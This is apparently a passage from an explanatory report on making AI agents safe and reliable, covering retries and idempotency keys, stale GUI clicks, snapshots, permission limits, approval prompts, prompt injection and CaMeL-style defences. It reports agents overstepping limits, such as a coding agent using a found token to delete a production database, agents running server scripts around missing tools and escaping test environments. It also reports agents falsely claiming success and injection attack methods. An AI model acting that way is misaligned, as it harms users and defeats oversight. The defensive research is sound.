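Results need similar protection, because a fixed-size summary can't hold an ever-growing list of sent messages. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that the harness can store the full conversation elsewhere and let the agent search it. The agent also has to know that something is missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that it otherwise has little reason to search. For agents that use a screen, some details are better forgotten. The summaries in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) keep the task's progress but omit old screen locations, because the buttons may have moved.

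### A crash after ticket 22

Suppose the employee has approved a list of 40 tickets and wants each owner to hear about it before the ticket closes. The agent writes this:

```python
for t in approved:
    helpdesk.message(t.owner, f"Closing ticket {t.id}: idle 90 days.")
    helpdesk.close(t.id, reason="inactive")
```

The script crashes after ticket 22, and the agent reruns it from the start, so 22 owners get the same message twice. The help desk software then rejects the requests to close their tickets, which are already closed.

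Searching again for open tickets would skip those 22, but the script may have crashed partway through ticket 23. If it had messaged the owner but not yet closed the ticket, the owner would get a second message. If the script instead closed each ticket before messaging its owner, a crash between the two steps would leave the owner uninformed, and the new search wouldn't find the ticket.

A safer version records each ticket as it goes:

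```python
done = read_log("stale-tickets.log")
for t in approved:
    if t.id in done:
        continue
    helpdesk.message(t.owner, f"Closing ticket {t.id}: idle 90 days.",
                     key=f"stale-dec-{t.id}")
    helpdesk.close(t.id, reason="inactive")
    append_log("stale-tickets.log", t.id)
```

The log reduces the possible duplicates from 22 to one, which can still occur if the script crashes after sending a message but before logging it. The `key` prevents that last duplicate if the help desk supports idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let the server recognise a repeated request. The server then returns the original result instead of sending the message again. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is usually idempotent, but sending a message isn't unless it carries a key.

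The key has to stay the same when the script runs again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) builds its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. This works for a quick retry, but if the agent restarts an hour later or rewords the message, the key changes and the owner gets a second message. A key made from the job's name and the ticket number stays the same in both cases.

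A dry run, which lists the planned changes without making them, would also have helped, because before the second attempt it would have shown 40 messages where the employee expected 18. A transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the help desk could close all 40 tickets in one transaction, a crash after the 22nd would leave every ticket open, and the closing step would be safe to repeat. The messages would still have gone out, so the script should save them as drafts in the same transaction and send them only after it succeeds.

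Agents that don't write scripts have this problem too. An agent that makes single tool calls can use the saved conversation as its log, and can attach keys if the tools accept them. An agent that clicks "Send" usually has no key to attach, so after a crash it has to open each ticket's history and look for the message.

### When a call times out

Errors often occur without a crash. For example, an agent asks the server to send a message, gets a timeout after 30 seconds, and can't tell whether the message was sent. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on such failures in 25,930 runs, using six simulated services, including billing, email and tickets.

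In the simplest case, the server had acted and only its reply was lost. The six frontier models repeated the action in 0.5% of these runs, because they checked before trying again, while two weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the request was still on its way and took effect later, the frontier models checked, found nothing and tried again, causing a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, because no error prompted the models to check.

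Li proves that checking whether a request ran before resending it can't solve the delayed case. Suppose a request times out and either never ran or will run δ seconds after the timeout. An agent that always finishes the job when the request never ran must resend it within some time T. If lookups lag λ seconds behind the actual state and δ > T + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until it resends. It therefore also resends when the first request is still coming, and the action happens twice.

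Waiting works if there is a known limit on the delay. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds and the harness waited two minutes before checking, 99% of runs were right, meaning the job was done and nothing was duplicated. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84% of runs right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached a key to every write, 94% of runs were right, in 1.5 minutes.

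Offering keys on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the agents used them without being told to. When agents retried delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The agent made up a new key for two other retries, and both caused duplicates.

Being able to check whether a write succeeded can even make duplicates more likely. The frontier models duplicated 28% to 31% of the non-repeatable writes they could check, compared with 13% of the writes they couldn't check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a human operator. Automatic retries that the model couldn't see were worse still, cutting the share of correct runs from 72% to 50%.

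Li deliberately put a fault in nearly every run, so these rates show how agents respond to faults, not how often faults occur. Perhaps the most worrying result is that agents rarely noticed duplicates. In 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### A click on a screen that has changed

A structured call identifies its target explicitly, so if a colleague has already closed ticket 1182, only that call fails, with an error, and the other 39 are unaffected. In the graphical interface, the model clicks a screen position. If the colleague's change removes a row between the model's last view of the screen and its click, the rows below move up and the click opens a different ticket without any error.

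*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested how much this matters with five small tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon. When the screen was paused until the model responded, Qwen3.8-27B hit the balloon every time. When the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels per second, the model missed every time, even though its click arrived before the deadline. Replacing the click's coordinates with the balloon's latest position, without calling the model again, brought success back to 100%.

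Asking the model again can make the result worse. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the original click landed on it in every trial, but asking again took so long that the new click always missed. Asking again worked well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still, as when a login code expired and a new one replaced it.

Chen and Wang distinguish four timing failures: the agent never sees a change, ignores newer evidence it already has, commits to an action just before a change makes it wrong, or acts too late. A faster model helps most with the last. Their fix for old coordinates has to be written separately for each task. Most office pages move far less than a balloon, though *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that web pages routinely shift as parts of them finish loading.

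A more general precaution is to take a new screenshot just before each click and cancel the click if something important has changed. It is hard to decide which changes are important. According to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), comparing whole screens can raise false alarms over small animations, while comparing only the area around the target misses a new window elsewhere. Checking the list of open windows misses a window that was already open but hidden.

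Structured calls can also rely on outdated information. If an owner replies to ticket 1182 after the search, `close_ticket` closes an active ticket. An API can prevent this with a conditional write, which succeeds only if the ticket hasn't changed since the agent read it. A mouse click has no such safeguard unless the application itself checks for changes.

### Errors the agent sees and errors it doesn't

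| Interface | Usual error signal | Example of a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Structured calls | Typed error, such as "ticket already closed" | The server reports success after making only some of the changes |
| Code | Exit code, or a stack trace naming the line that failed | The script catches an error and carries on |
| Purpose-built commands | Rejected edit with an explanation | A valid edit changes the wrong line |
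| Graphical interface | The next screenshot | The document looks right, but the application hasn't saved it |

A typed error is the easiest to act on because it identifies what went wrong with one operation. A stack trace gives more detail about the code but little about the outside world. After the ticket script's crash, it would show the line that failed on ticket 23 but not the 22 messages already sent. A screenshot is the most ambiguous. If the ticket list looks the same after a click, the click may have missed, the page may be slow, or the change may have worked without the list refreshing.

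Agents mostly cope with the errors they can see. Bechard and colleagues found similar rates of API and shell errors in the terminal agent's successful and failed ServiceNow runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Silent failures are harder, because nothing prompts the agent to try something else. On ERPNext, a script can set `so_required=1` without getting an error, but agents learned by trial and error that this allows invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests.

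The best protection is to check a change by a different route from the one used to make it. After clicking "Close" on 40 tickets, an agent could use the API to count how many are still open. If it closed them through the API, it could open one in the browser.

### Snapshots and what they can't undo

Returning to an earlier state is sometimes easier than repairing an error. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files together before each model decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, write a note about what it has learned and resume from there with the note. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini both succeeded more often this way than by carrying on or by starting over with notes.

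*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how Cline, a coding agent, lets users restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring both together matters because if a user restores only the files, the agent's history still includes edits that are no longer in them.

A desktop is harder to save because much of its state is in running programs. TClone puts the whole desktop, including the program that draws the windows, in a container. To make a copy, it briefly freezes the running programs and recreates them in a second container. The two containers share memory, and the system copies a part of it only when one of them changes that part. TClone saves the snapshot to disk in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

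An agent can therefore try several ways of filling in a form from the same starting point, keep the copy that worked and discard the rest. Making 16 copies took about 10 seconds, compared with over 50 for CRIU, a standard tool for saving and restoring Linux programs. Whole tasks ran up to 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU and 1.9 times as fast as with virtual machines. Huang and colleagues measured speed and memory use but not whether agents completed more tasks.

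A snapshot can restore only what is inside the container, so it can't remove emails from the owners' inboxes, which are on other machines. When TClone copies a desktop, it closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't safely treat two copies as the same user. It doesn't roll back sent emails or payments, and AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace's files. An apology or a refund is a new action and doesn't undo the original one. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it is refunded, because the customer still paid twice.

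Rolling back can cause duplicate messages. Suppose the ticket script has sent 22 messages when someone restores the desktop to its state before the job began. If the log was on that desktop, it is now empty, and the next run messages those 22 owners again. The log should therefore be stored outside the snapshot. TClone can also hold external actions until someone approves them, so all 40 messages could wait until the employee has checked the tickets.

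## Does a narrower action space limit the damage of mistakes?

Snapshots can't undo everything, so a company has to prevent some mistakes instead of repairing them. One way is to give the agent fewer actions. If the help-desk agent can only search for tickets, close them and message their owners, it can't delete anything by mistake.

The argument for restriction needs three premises:

1. An agent can't do what it has no action for.
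2. Developers can tell harmful operations apart from useful ones, and so remove only the harmful ones.
3. The agent can't combine the remaining actions to cause the same harm.

If all three premises are true, a catalogue of structured tools, whose developers choose every operation in advance, is the safest interface, and an open shell is one of the most dangerous. None of the premises is obviously false, but many real systems don't meet the conditions these premises require.

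### Removing a tool without removing the operation

The first premise can fail because a developer can remove a tool and leave the operation available by another route. Bechard and colleagues saw this in their ServiceNow tests, where the catalogue had no tool for some of the data the tasks required. On 12 tasks, the tool agent got the data by creating a small program on the ServiceNow server and running it with the privileges of the agent's account, which is harder to audit than a plain request for the data.

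The same thing happens with files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 77 of them, the harness's rules covered its own file tools but not the shell. An agent blocked from opening a file with the reading tool could still print it with the shell command `cat`.

So the first premise holds only if no general-purpose action remains, such as a shell, `execute_sql` or `api_call`. If one does, the agent can do whatever the account it runs under is allowed to do. Many agents run under the user's account and inherit all of its access, which Huang and colleagues call ambient authority. On an ordinary desktop, that access includes browser logins, private files and keys to other servers.

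Most of this access is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues found that agents and people working on OSWorld tasks used about a quarter of the computer's more than 400 system calls (requests that a program makes to the operating system) and a tiny fraction of its more than 100,000 files. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires, so the help-desk agent would have its own account, with fewer rights than the employee's.

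### Changes nobody asked for

To check whether agents make fewer unwanted changes when they use narrow tools, Bechard and colleagues audited every request to change data in 5,825 runs, about half by the terminal agent and half by the tool agent.

Some tasks asked only for information, so any change was a mistake. The terminal agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs on these tasks, and the tool agent did so in 2 of 466. In the clearest case, the task was to read the access token for a GitLab news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one.

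The difference fits the argument, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The terminal agent's 1.9% rate is low, but at that rate a company running 1,000 lookups a day would see about 19 attempted changes.

The researchers also looked for duplicates in 200 runs that each called for one new record. The terminal agent created a second record in two runs and the tool agent in none. This is weak evidence that the tool agent avoids duplicates, because it completed only 2% of those tasks.

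The audit covers what the agents requested, not what the platforms contained afterward. It excludes the web agent because a click that submits a form looks the same in its log as a click that opens a menu.

### One rule in four interfaces

That problem with clicks also affects anyone who wants to restrict an agent. Suppose the company forbids the agent to delete tickets or to close more than 50 per job.

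With structured calls, this is easy. The developer leaves out `delete_ticket`, and the server counts the calls to `close_ticket` and refuses the 51st.

When agents act through code, searching each script or command for dangerous words doesn't work well as a safeguard. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. To prevent deletions, a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, must also catch `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others.

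A better approach is to run the script under an account that can't delete tickets and to send its requests through a proxy. The proxy is a separate program that holds the login and compares each request with a list:

```
GET    /tickets                        allow
PATCH  /tickets/{id}  status=closed    allow, up to 50 per job
POST   /messages                       allow, up to 50 per job
anything else                          refuse
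```

The last line matters because the help desk might have a bulk request that closes 600 tickets at once, which would otherwise count as a single request. If a script has to go through this proxy and has no other login it can use, the same rule applies to it as to the named tools.

A purpose-built command such as `tickets close` can count the tickets it closes. But agents usually run such commands in a full shell, and if that shell can reach the help desk any other way, the company still needs the proxy.

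The rule is hardest to apply to the graphical interface. A click at (212, 148) might open the filter menu on one screen and press "Delete" on the next. The harness could look up the element under the pointer in the accessibility tree and block clicks on anything labelled "Delete". But the agent could still press a keyboard shortcut or click "OK" in a dialog whose text mentions deletion, and some applications have no usable tree. Removing the right to delete from the agent's help desk account is simpler. The limit of 50 is harder to enforce this way, since account roles usually control which operations a user may perform, not how many times.

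### Telling harmful operations from useful ones

Deleting tickets is an easy case for the second premise because this agent never needs to do it. Closing tickets is a harder case because the agent must close tickets to do its job, but does damage if it closes the wrong ones.

Sandboxes have the same difficulty. A sandbox that confines a coding agent to its project folder can prevent only harm outside that folder. Such harm was involved in 42% of the accidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues examined. In most of the others, the agent damaged files that it plausibly needed to be able to change. A sandbox can also be too strict and block a project's tests or build. Many harnesses then offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers lead some users to turn the sandbox off.

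The same action can also be harmless or harmful depending on its target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

Software can sort tools by their likely consequences, but only roughly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy in which Claude Sonnet 5 reads each tool's name, description and schema and labels what the tool does, such as spending money or deleting something. On 100 tools, many deliberately ambiguous, its main label matched the one people gave for 90%, and its full set of action labels matched for 69%. Even a perfect label would describe only what a tool can do in general, so `close_ticket` would get the same label whether the ticket is stale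 or a customer wrote in it this morning.

The downside of narrowing an interface is clearest in *The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 44 known security flaws in 12 families of web applications. The researchers built three interfaces for agents. The first had a tool for each documented operation, the second had a tool for each ordinary workflow, and the third had a single tool that accepted a request in plain English. Behind that single tool, a planner matched the request to a fixed list of intents and filled in typed values. The interface designers worked from legitimate tasks and didn't see the flaws. The researchers then played a malicious user who told an agent to exploit each flaw.

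| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate workflows supported | Legitimate attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool per operation | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| One tool per workflow | 91% | 84% | 82% |
| Plain-English requests | 39% | 46% | 41% |

The only interface that blocked many attacks also prevented more than half of the legitimate workflows. This seems to weaken the second premise, since it suggests that removing harmful operations mostly means removing useful ones.

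But restricting the values an agent can send may be more precise than removing operations. All three interfaces supported 21 of the workflows, which corresponded to 17 of the flaws. Attackers could exploit 16 of those flaws with a tool per operation, 15 with a tool per workflow and nine with plain-English requests. In six of the eight attacks that failed with plain-English requests, the request reached the right operation, but the planner didn't pass on the malicious value. This supports narrow schemas, such as one that accepts only a ticket number and one of three reasons.

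The choice of agent mattered much less. With the workflow tools, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build exploited between 38 and 40 of the 44 flaws, and none of their failures came from a refusal. The study tested deliberate attacks, so its percentages don't measure how often an honest agent would do such damage by mistake. The researchers also built the interfaces themselves, and other designs might block more attacks with fewer drawbacks.

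### Harm made of permitted steps

The third premise fails when each step is allowed but the result isn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file's name is ordinary, so a rule that checks only this call has no basis for blocking it.

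Yang, Hu and colleagues found a similar case in a practice application with a flawed refund process. The malicious user asked only for the last step, a change to an order's status, which did not produce a refund on its own. The agent looked up the order and started a return without being asked, and the application then paid a refund for an item nobody had sent back.

Catching such combinations requires a record of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from, treating a new file as derived from everything read in the step that created it. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent caused a forbidden result in 5.0% of runs, down from 43.3%, with little disruption to legitimate work. A script that reads many files before writing one might cause more false alarms, because the new file would inherit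 the restrictions on all of them.

### Limits on the account instead of the action

Advocates of code argue, with good reason, that an agent should be restricted through its account permissions and isolation rather than the format of its actions. Bechard and colleagues point out that in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of their terminal agent's tool calls on ServiceNow used `curl` to send web requests. A list of permitted commands would have to include `curl`, which can reach the whole API. They recommend an account with a limited role, read-only access for lookups, a container that can contact only the platform, and a proxy that holds the login.

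Under those conditions, it matters much less whether the agent writes JSON or Python. But Bechard and colleagues argue for this design without testing it, and their own agent could read its login details. Isolation can also fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that reached real systems through a misconfigured test environment, and OpenAI has also disclosed that agents got out of a test environment.

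An accident at PocketOS, a car rental software company, shows why the account matters. In April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was working on the company's staging system, a separate copy for testing. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, the agent hit a login problem, found an access token for the cloud provider Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

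Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that that single request also deleted the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that the backups were on the same volume, that Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and that broad token permissions let the agent reach beyond staging. Most of these details come from PocketOS's founder. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2026) says the story ended happily thanks to Railway.

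A token that worked only in staging or a sandbox that couldn't contact Railway would have stopped the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have limited the loss. A filter for commands such as `rm` wouldn't have helped, because the agent deleted the volume with a web request. A tool catalogue with no tool for deleting volumes would have worked only if the agent also had no shell, which a coding agent usually needs.

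Other accidents call for different limits. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unquoted `~` means the home directory in a shell. A sandbox that allowed changes only in the project folder would have prevented that. The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's inbox needed permission only to read the emails and suggest deletions. As Yan notes, a plain-language instruction like Yue's isn't necessarily an enforced limit.

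Another option is to let the agent make changes but keep them separate until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this and also lets the agent see what each command did and undo it. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS protects files against overwriting and deletion, which made up 83% of the accidents and attacks in the reports, but it can't undo a password leak.

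### Asking a person first

When a rule can't separate a good action from a bad one, the harness can ask the user to approve the action. This works with any interface, including the graphical one, but people get tired of being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those commands are probably safe. To test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no data of their own at risk, which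 may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, but these factors probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Its participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the task required.

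Showing people fewer approval prompts doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or blocked every action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20 percentage points lower. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and people in it had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups' screens differed in several ways, so the rules may not be the only cause, but fatigue from too many prompts can't explain why the second group blocked fewer unwanted actions.

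The content of the prompt seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 people requests like the one to send `report.csv`. When the prompt gave a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% with the exact details of the call, and to 32.5% with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. When the prompt also stated the combined effect ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows"), people still approved 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance. The better prompts took about twice as long to read.

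People are more critical of plans than of single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A company could use this by having the employee approve the list of 40 tickets once, then setting the proxy to allow only those tickets to be closed. If the agent tries to close ticket 1128 instead of 1182, the proxy blocks the request, whether it came from a tool call or a script.

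## Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An agent that stays within every limit can still do harm if someone other than the employee tells it to. Anyone who can open a ticket on the company's help desk can write in it, and the agent has to read what they write. If someone leaves a comment on ticket 1182 asking the agent to email the customer list to an outside address, the agent may treat the request as part of its task. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

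Prompt injection works because a model receives everything as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that an agent's prompt combines the user's request with the text of emails and web pages, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the request and ignore instructions in the other text. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

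### Where the instructions get in

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses "entry point" to mean a channel through which an attacker can reach an agent. Every interface has entry points, but they differ in who can write to them and how much the agent trusts what it finds there.

Tool results are the most ordinary place for planted instructions, since a tool like `search_tickets` returns whatever customers have typed. Tool descriptions are more sensitive because they sit beside the developer's instructions in the system message. But only someone who controls the server can write these descriptions, so the risk comes mainly from servers that outsiders run.

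Skills are a difficult case because the agent is supposed to follow them. A rule such as "treat files as information, never as instructions" would make every skill useless. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillSafetyBench* that a skill may also come with scripts, settings and stored memories that the user didn't write. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) found that malicious skills also affected later agents through the database records and documents they left behind.

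Anything visible on a screen can be used to mislead an agent, including reviews, advertisements and pop-ups. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen when a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. A sentence in the review may persuade the agent to use the Title field instead. Or the agent may choose the correct field, but a misleading advertisement makes it click inside the Title field. Structured calls avoid the second problem because they name the target field.

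### Three tests with high attack rates

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in messages, web pages, social posts, stored files and tool responses on Android phones. Their 142 tasks use 13 real apps, and the user's request is always harmless. An attack counted as a success if the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal. Between 40.4% and 66.9% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent.

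Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and a small model, MAI-UI-8B, the lowest. These rates leave out tasks in which the agent never reached the planted text, as happened to MAI-UI-8B in 53 of the 142. Over all the tasks, its rate would be 25%, but part of that apparent safety would come from its having reached the planted text less often.

A warning in the system prompt cut the attack rate for Qwen3.5 from 51.6% to 37.0%, but the number of tasks the agent completed safely rose only from 58 to 60. The attack rate fell mostly because the agent gave up more often. Runs in which it neither followed the attacker nor finished the task rose from two to 20.

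SkillSafetyBench runs a similar test on command-line agents. Jin and colleagues made 155 cases from 47 ordinary tasks by tampering with the skills or the files around them. A program then checks for evidence of the intended harm. The attack success rate ranged from 15.5% against Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to 50.3% against Codex with GLM-5.1. On average, agents were most vulnerable to misleading examples and background material (58.7%) and least vulnerable to tampering with the programs that run their code (19.2%).

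An agent that completes more tasks than others can still be vulnerable to attack. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks under attack, 42.6%, but the attacks succeeded in 41.8% of cases.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-BLIND, a benchmark that gives computer-using agents 300 desktop tasks with harmless instructions. Most agents did something harmful in over 90% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0%, and in 92.7% when it worked within a multi-agent system, apparently because splitting up the task hid its harmful purpose.

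Only part of this is prompt injection, though. In 141 of the tasks, the harm comes from carrying out the request itself, such as sending an outsider a document that contains passwords. The other 159 involve hazards in the agent's environment, such as phishing sites, illegal content and misleading pop-ups. The 50 pop-up tasks come closest to planted instructions. In those tasks, the attack worked on Sonnet 4.5 94% of the time and on Claude Opus 4.5 44% of the time.

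| Test | Agents | What counts as a successful attack | Runs per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileWorldSafety | Phone agents that use the screen and some tools | A step towards the attacker's goal, out of tasks where the agent reached the planted text | One | 40.4–66.9% |
| SkillSafetyBench | Command-line agents | Evidence of the intended harm, out of all cases | One | 15.5–50.3% |
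| OS-BLIND | Desktop agents that use the screen | Harm in at least one run, out of all tasks | Three | 48% (Opus 4.5) to over 90% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the interfaces by safety. Differences in how the tests count successful attacks could alone produce a gap as large as the one between command lines, which have the lowest rates in the table, and desktops, which have the highest. For example, an attack that works in 40% of single runs works at least once in three independent runs 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The tests also use different attacks and models, and most of the models are at least two generations old.

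### The same attack through different channels

A fair comparison would plant the same comment in the same ticket, then give one model the same job three times, once with tool calls, once with a shell and once with the graphical interface. None of the three tests does this, and no published experiment seems to.

SkillSafetyBench ran two models in two harnesses each, with the same tasks and attacks. With GLM-5.1, attacks succeeded in 50.3% of cases in Codex and 33.5% in Claude Code. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 33.5% and 34.2%. So the harness can matter a lot for one model and very little for another, even though both harnesses give the agent a command line.

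In MobileWorldSafety, all six agents were least likely to follow instructions planted in tool responses. Attacks reduced the number of screen-only tasks Qwen3.5 completed from 59 to 35, but the number of tasks with MCP tools only from 15 to 14. Chen and colleagues credit the strict format of tool responses. That may be right, but the tasks and planted instructions differed too, and only 22 of the 142 tasks had MCP tools.

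The closest thing to a controlled experiment is by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*. They gave ten models the same tasks with the same planted instructions, either as text or as a picture of that text. One of their tests was AgentDojo, in which agents call tools for banking, travel and office work. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, picture |
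|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The picture version lowered the rate for every model except Opus 4.7, which was already at zero. Zhang and colleagues think this is because models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text and learn to treat pictures as things to describe. In support, they found that the gap was largely absent before instruction training, and that training on harmless instructions in pictures eroded it.

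The experiment doesn't show that an agent that reads screenshots is safer than one that reads text. The agents made structured tool calls in both versions, so only the input changed. The harness also drew the pictures itself, in plain black on white. On a real screen, an attacker may control the layout, the buttons and individual pixels, and Zhang and colleagues say their method gives no protection against attacks that use images. Training an agent to act on screenshots might also narrow the gap.

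The near-zero rates for the best models came from attacks with fixed wording, so they don't prove that those models are safe. When people and programs could refine their attacks on AgentDojo tasks, the worst-case success rate against GPT-5.4 mini was 83.3% with text and 31.0% with pictures.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Willison argues that a defence that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker only has to find the other 1%. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, is instead designed to limit what a model can do if planted text fools it.

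Suppose an employee tells the agent, "Ask the supplier on ticket 1182 when the part will arrive." A system like CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model sees the employee's request and the available tools, but no tickets. It writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python:

```python
ticket = get_ticket(1182)
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the supplier's email address", ticket,
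    output_type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Ticket 1182",
           body="When will the part arrive?")
```

2. A custom interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket's text in a variable, which the planner never sees.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the ticket. It has no tools, and here it can return only an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Since `address` came from the ticket, and customers can write in tickets, the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
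5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address isn't on a trusted list, it can ask the employee to approve the message.

A request for the customer list in a comment now has no effect, because the program has no step that fetches the list, and the only model that reads the comment can't call a tool. The comment might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, which steps 4 and 5 are meant to catch.

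The two attacks target control flow (which operations run, in what order and under what conditions) and data flow (which values go into those operations). Keeping the planner away from the tickets protects the control flow. Willison proposed that separation in 2023, but it did not protect the data flow, so a planted instruction could still change the recipient of an email. CaMeL's tags and policies address this.

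Here, writing code makes the agent safer than ordinary tool calling. An agent that chooses its calls one at a time reads each result before choosing the next, so one planted comment can affect every later call. CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before reading any results. The added safety comes from this order and from the special interpreter, not from Python, so an agent that reads the tickets first and then writes an ordinary script doesn't get it.

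Other researchers have built on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check of each plan before it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such systems mathematically and proves noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted data can't change any value the system labels as trusted. CaMeL's restricted Python doesn't let the planner define its own functions, but the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) allows the full Scala language and checks what the code may access before running it.

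CaMeL requires someone to write and maintain its policies, and frequent requests for approval can bring back approval fatigue. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67% and think many of the failures come from treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They also note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the text it shows the user, so a summary of a ticket could pass a planted instruction on to the employee.

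The design can't handle some jobs. If the employee says "follow the checklist in ticket 1182", the planner can't write the program, because the steps are in the text it isn't allowed to read.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Ordinary work on a screen has much the same difficulty. A planner given `get_ticket` and `send_email` can write the program above without seeing anything, but to plan clicks through the help desk's website, it would need to see whether the agent is logged in, whether a cookie banner covers the page and where the ticket is.

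Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, deal with this by having the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. Part of such a plan for the help desk might look like this:

```python
screen = describe_screen("Is anything covering the page?")
if verify(screen, "A cookie banner is visible") == "OK":
    click(find("button that closes the cookie banner"))
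click(find("row for ticket 1182"))
```

A quarantined model looks at the screen, and its answers determine which branch the program takes. It also supplies the coordinates for each click. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might plausibly happen.

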